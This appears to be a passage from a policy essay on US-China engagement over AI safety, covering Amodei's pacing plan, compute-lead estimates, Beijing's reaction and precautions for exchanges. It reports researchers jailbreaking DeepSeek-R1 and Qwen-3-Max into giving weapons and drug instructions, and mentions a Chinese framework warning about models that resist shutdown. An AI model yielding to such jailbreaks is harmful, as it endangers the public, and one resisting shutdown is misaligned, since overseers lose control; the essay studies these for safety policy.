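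The early nuclear age is a poor precedent for this plan. In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal and tested its own bomb three years later. McGuire prefers the example of 1963, when the two countries agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis. But by his own account, fear of a shared catastrophe changed their minds, not a widening gap.

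McGuire's view of verification is also hard to defend. He says that any agreement would be impossible to verify today but expects better American models to detect violations later. Nobody has shown that an AI model can find a secret training run. A safety-only agenda would be difficult to agree on, because TC260 counts export controls among the safety risks of AI. McGuire is more convincing when he says that talks alone won't change Beijing's priorities.

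Even a well-run incident channel may fail if the incident starts in China. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks a major security incident could change how Beijing manages open-weight releases. But the Trivium China Podcast cites China's handling of COVID-19 as a sign that Beijing would withhold information about what had happened. American officials could then make a serious mistake by assuming that silence on the channel meant all was well.

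### Amodei's lead and the case for mutual visibility

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps to pace AI development. AI companies would first give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei doesn't want a slowdown to let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, so he supports chip restrictions and measures against distillation and model theft.

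Amodei (2026) kept to this position in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he welcomes the incident channel with China and wants more coordination on safety, but would hold "the line on export controls". He and McGuire therefore agree on chips, but they differ on how American companies should use their lead. Amodei would use some of it to develop AI more slowly and carefully. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from keeping them behind, which is a reason to examine his argument closely but doesn't make it wrong.

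A country can safely give up part of its lead only if it knows how large the lead is. Advocates of mutual visibility want each side to know enough about the other's models, tests and accidents that it doesn't have to assume the worst. In 1960 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and satellite photographs soon showed that it was far behind. The United States kept building missiles anyway, so better information doesn't guarantee restraint, though it does remove one bad reason to rush.

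AI models are easier to inspect than germ laboratories were, at least on one side. If a Chinese developer claims that its open-weight model refuses to help with a biological weapon, Britain's AI Security Institute can download the model and test the claim. Chinese testers can't examine the best American models in the same way, because those are closed. Neither side can check a model that a developer keeps for its own use, which is where self-improving AI would probably appear first.

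In assessing how much America would lose by slowing down alone, ChinaTalk distinguishes between limits on the inputs to development, such as computing power, and delays before release. Suppose Chinese companies gain six months by following American ones. If American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new American models to learn from, and America's lead might barely change.

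Limits on computing power would shorten America's lead over China more than ordinary safety rules would. If a sixteenfold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months, each of its four doublings is worth a little over three. Giving up half of America's computing power would therefore shorten its lead of roughly seven months by about three. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that ordinary safety rules would affect the race so little that even the direction of that effect is uncertain.

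These calculations assume that AI progress will continue to depend on computing power as it has so far. If AI systems start to do most AI research, a three-month lead could become much more valuable, as Amodei fears, and past data would be a poor guide. ChinaTalk's conclusion also weakens one argument for engagement, because America has less need of an agreement with China if it can safely regulate on its own.

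The US government is in little immediate danger of slowing down too much. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump has opposed calls for a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". No agreement with China requires an American company to delay anything. The more realistic danger is that officials feel reassured by a phrase such as "joint guardrails" and stop asking what it covers. Comparing Chinese delegates' promises with outside testers' findings on the next Chinese model would show whether the promises deserve trust.

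### The China Media Project's answer to *Nature*

In late 2025, *Nature* published an opinion article titled "China is leading the world in AI governance: other countries must engage". The article argued that China's commitment to regulation was a reason to let it lead international efforts, and urged governments to join the proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. The China Media Project disagreed strongly in "Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?", published in its newsletter, *Lingua Sinica*.

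The project's researchers tried to jailbreak Chinese chatbots, or trick them into breaking their own rules. They report that DeepSeek-R1 gave them accurate instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and several explosives. Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max did so too, in response to a trick that people had used on ChatGPT three years earlier. OpenAI had long since fixed the flaw, and it closed the researchers' accounts after they tried just one of these prompts.

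This is striking but informal evidence. The project studies media, and it takes a biologist to judge whether instructions for making anthrax would work. Its researchers needed about five minutes, which they contrast with the up to seven hours that Britain's AI Security Institute needed to break some models. Only the toughest models took seven hours, so the contrast exaggerates the usual difference. DeepSeek's own technical papers are better evidence. According to Lingua Sinica, they show a jailbreak rate up to three times as high as for comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. But Alibaba is also Chinese, and its models had lower rates, so DeepSeek's safeguards can't stand for those of all Chinese companies.

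The China Media Project also questions Beijing's motives. The State Council's 2017 plan for AI listed a stronger international position for China as the first benefit, before security and economic growth. Xi Jinping later said that AI could have a "lead goose effect", referring to the bird that sets the route for its flock. A country with such aims may value foreign partners partly because they make it look like a leader. The project adds that local officials often neglect safety when Beijing demands growth. It gives the example of a self-driving test car that hit two pedestrians in Hunan, although China already had standards for such cars. The gap between a rule and its enforcement is a fair concern, though a single road accident is weak evidence about chatbots.

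The project also writes that international cooperation is "a must", so its disagreement with *Nature* is mainly about leadership. A government that joins an organisation based in Shanghai gives Beijing some credit whether or not Chinese models become safer. Engineers who meet DeepSeek's staff to show them a jailbreak and how to prevent it give Beijing much less credit, and could make a widely copied model safer. Weak safeguards are a good reason for this kind of contact. The Future of Life Institute also gave xAI and Mistral failing grades, and few people would conclude that researchers should avoid American and French companies.

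Someone could test whether contact helps by running the same jailbreaks on each new model from companies that take part in safety exchanges and from companies that don't. The sample would be small, and more careful companies are probably more willing to take part, so a difference would be weak evidence that contact helps. But if there were no difference after several years, supporters of engagement would struggle to justify it by its effect on companies.

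### When a call for caution sounds like containment

Amodei published his first essay on 12 September 2026, four days after the American agencies' accusation and less than two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he used the essay to ask the US government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world.

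Chinese officials and state media reacted within two days. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. An editorial in the state newspaper *Global Times* dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook". Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder other countries' innovation. An opinion article in *China Daily* called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit".

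The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei openly asks for restrictions on China. The Decoder, a German technology site, also described an earlier essay of his, from June, as "Cold War logic in AI clothing". But a plan designed only to contain China would be unlikely to start by slowing down American companies, and Trump attacked calls for a slowdown as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

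Some English accounts also made the Chinese response look more official than it was. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi, while The Korea Times attributes it to the *Global Times* editorial. Readers who believe Xi personally rejected a proposal have much less reason to raise it again than those who know a newspaper did.

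Schaefer thinks the response looked dismissive, but that people who look no further miss how much AI regulation Beijing is already planning. In her view, China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. If she is right, Chinese officials could agree that AI agents need better controls and still reject any proposal meant to keep China behind. She also notes that China now describes a ban on distillation as an unfair trade practice and a sign of American hegemony. A dispute about copying models can therefore easily spread to safety talks.

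This could hurt Chinese safety advocates. Suppose a professor in Beijing recommends that developers delay a powerful model until it has been tested for loss of control. Before September, her opponents could say that the delay would cost too much. Now they can also say that she is repeating the advice of an American businessman who wants China to lose. Her argument is just as strong, but an official who accepts it now takes a greater political risk.

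There is little sign so far that this has happened. TC260 released its third framework, which warns about models that resist shutdown, on the same day that Guo criticised Amodei. Zeng Yi published his call for control over superhuman AI in a Party newspaper that month. Neither case is strong evidence, because the drafters must have finished most of the framework before they could have read the essay, and Zeng is senior enough to speak when a younger colleague might not. The next lists of signatories will be better evidence. Almost half of those who signed in Shanghai in 2025 worked at Chinese institutions. If that share fell sharply at the next dialogue, it would suggest that joint statements had become more dangerous to sign, especially if people who stayed away privately gave that as their reason.

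Western groups can reduce the suspicion by keeping safety work separate from campaigns for chip controls. An organisation that believes in the controls would then have to stay silent about them or leave exchanges with China to others. Lobbying for the controls while hiding this from Chinese partners would be worse. They could find out from English-language sources, and would have good reason to break off contact with a group that professed friendship while lobbying against their employers in Washington.

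### Precautions

Topics with little military or commercial value are the best place to start. In their study, Bucknall and colleagues favour work on protocols and verification. The distillation dispute is another reason to share a description of a test rather than thousands of a model's answers. If a topic has military uses, participants should ask what a partner would gain beyond what is already public.

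Participants should agree on what they will publish before they meet. Publishing harmless results openly lets critics see that nobody passed on secrets, and it gives both sides the same text to quote. Anyone who finds dangerous details, such as a working jailbreak for weapons questions, should first report them privately to the developer, with a date after which the finder may publish a general description. A joint statement should also list what the participants didn't discuss or couldn't verify. The leaders didn't do this in Shenzhen, so people had to guess what "joint guardrails" meant. Participants should also check both language versions carefully, especially wherever *anquan* appears.

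A group with a new idea for outreach should consult others before acting on it, particularly if it wants to address the Chinese public, because first impressions there are hard to reverse. Suppose ten groups independently consider the same harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it to be a good idea. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Consultation helps only if some of the people consulted know China well and are free to object, so a group shouldn't ask only those who hope to work on the project. No single organisation should have a veto, because it could block a good idea to protect its own position.

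Participants face different risks, and the organisers often face the smallest. A Californian who says something careless in Beijing can fly home, but a Chinese scholar can't easily leave her employer, government or family. Organisers should ask each participant in advance which subjects to avoid and whether they want their name or photograph published. They shouldn't ask for unpublished information about a company or ministry, even in casual conversation, because China's rules on state secrets are broad and a foreigner may not know what they cover. Researchers of Chinese origin who work in America need similar care, since American investigators may question them about the same conversations.

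The Chatham House Rule doesn't protect participants from surveillance, or from a colleague who breaks it. Notes therefore shouldn't record who said what, and participants shouldn't say anything that would put them in danger if it leaked. Western organisations should also avoid publicly praising a Chinese scientist as an ally against reckless developers, even though their donors may like to hear it, because her opponents at home can quote the praise against her.
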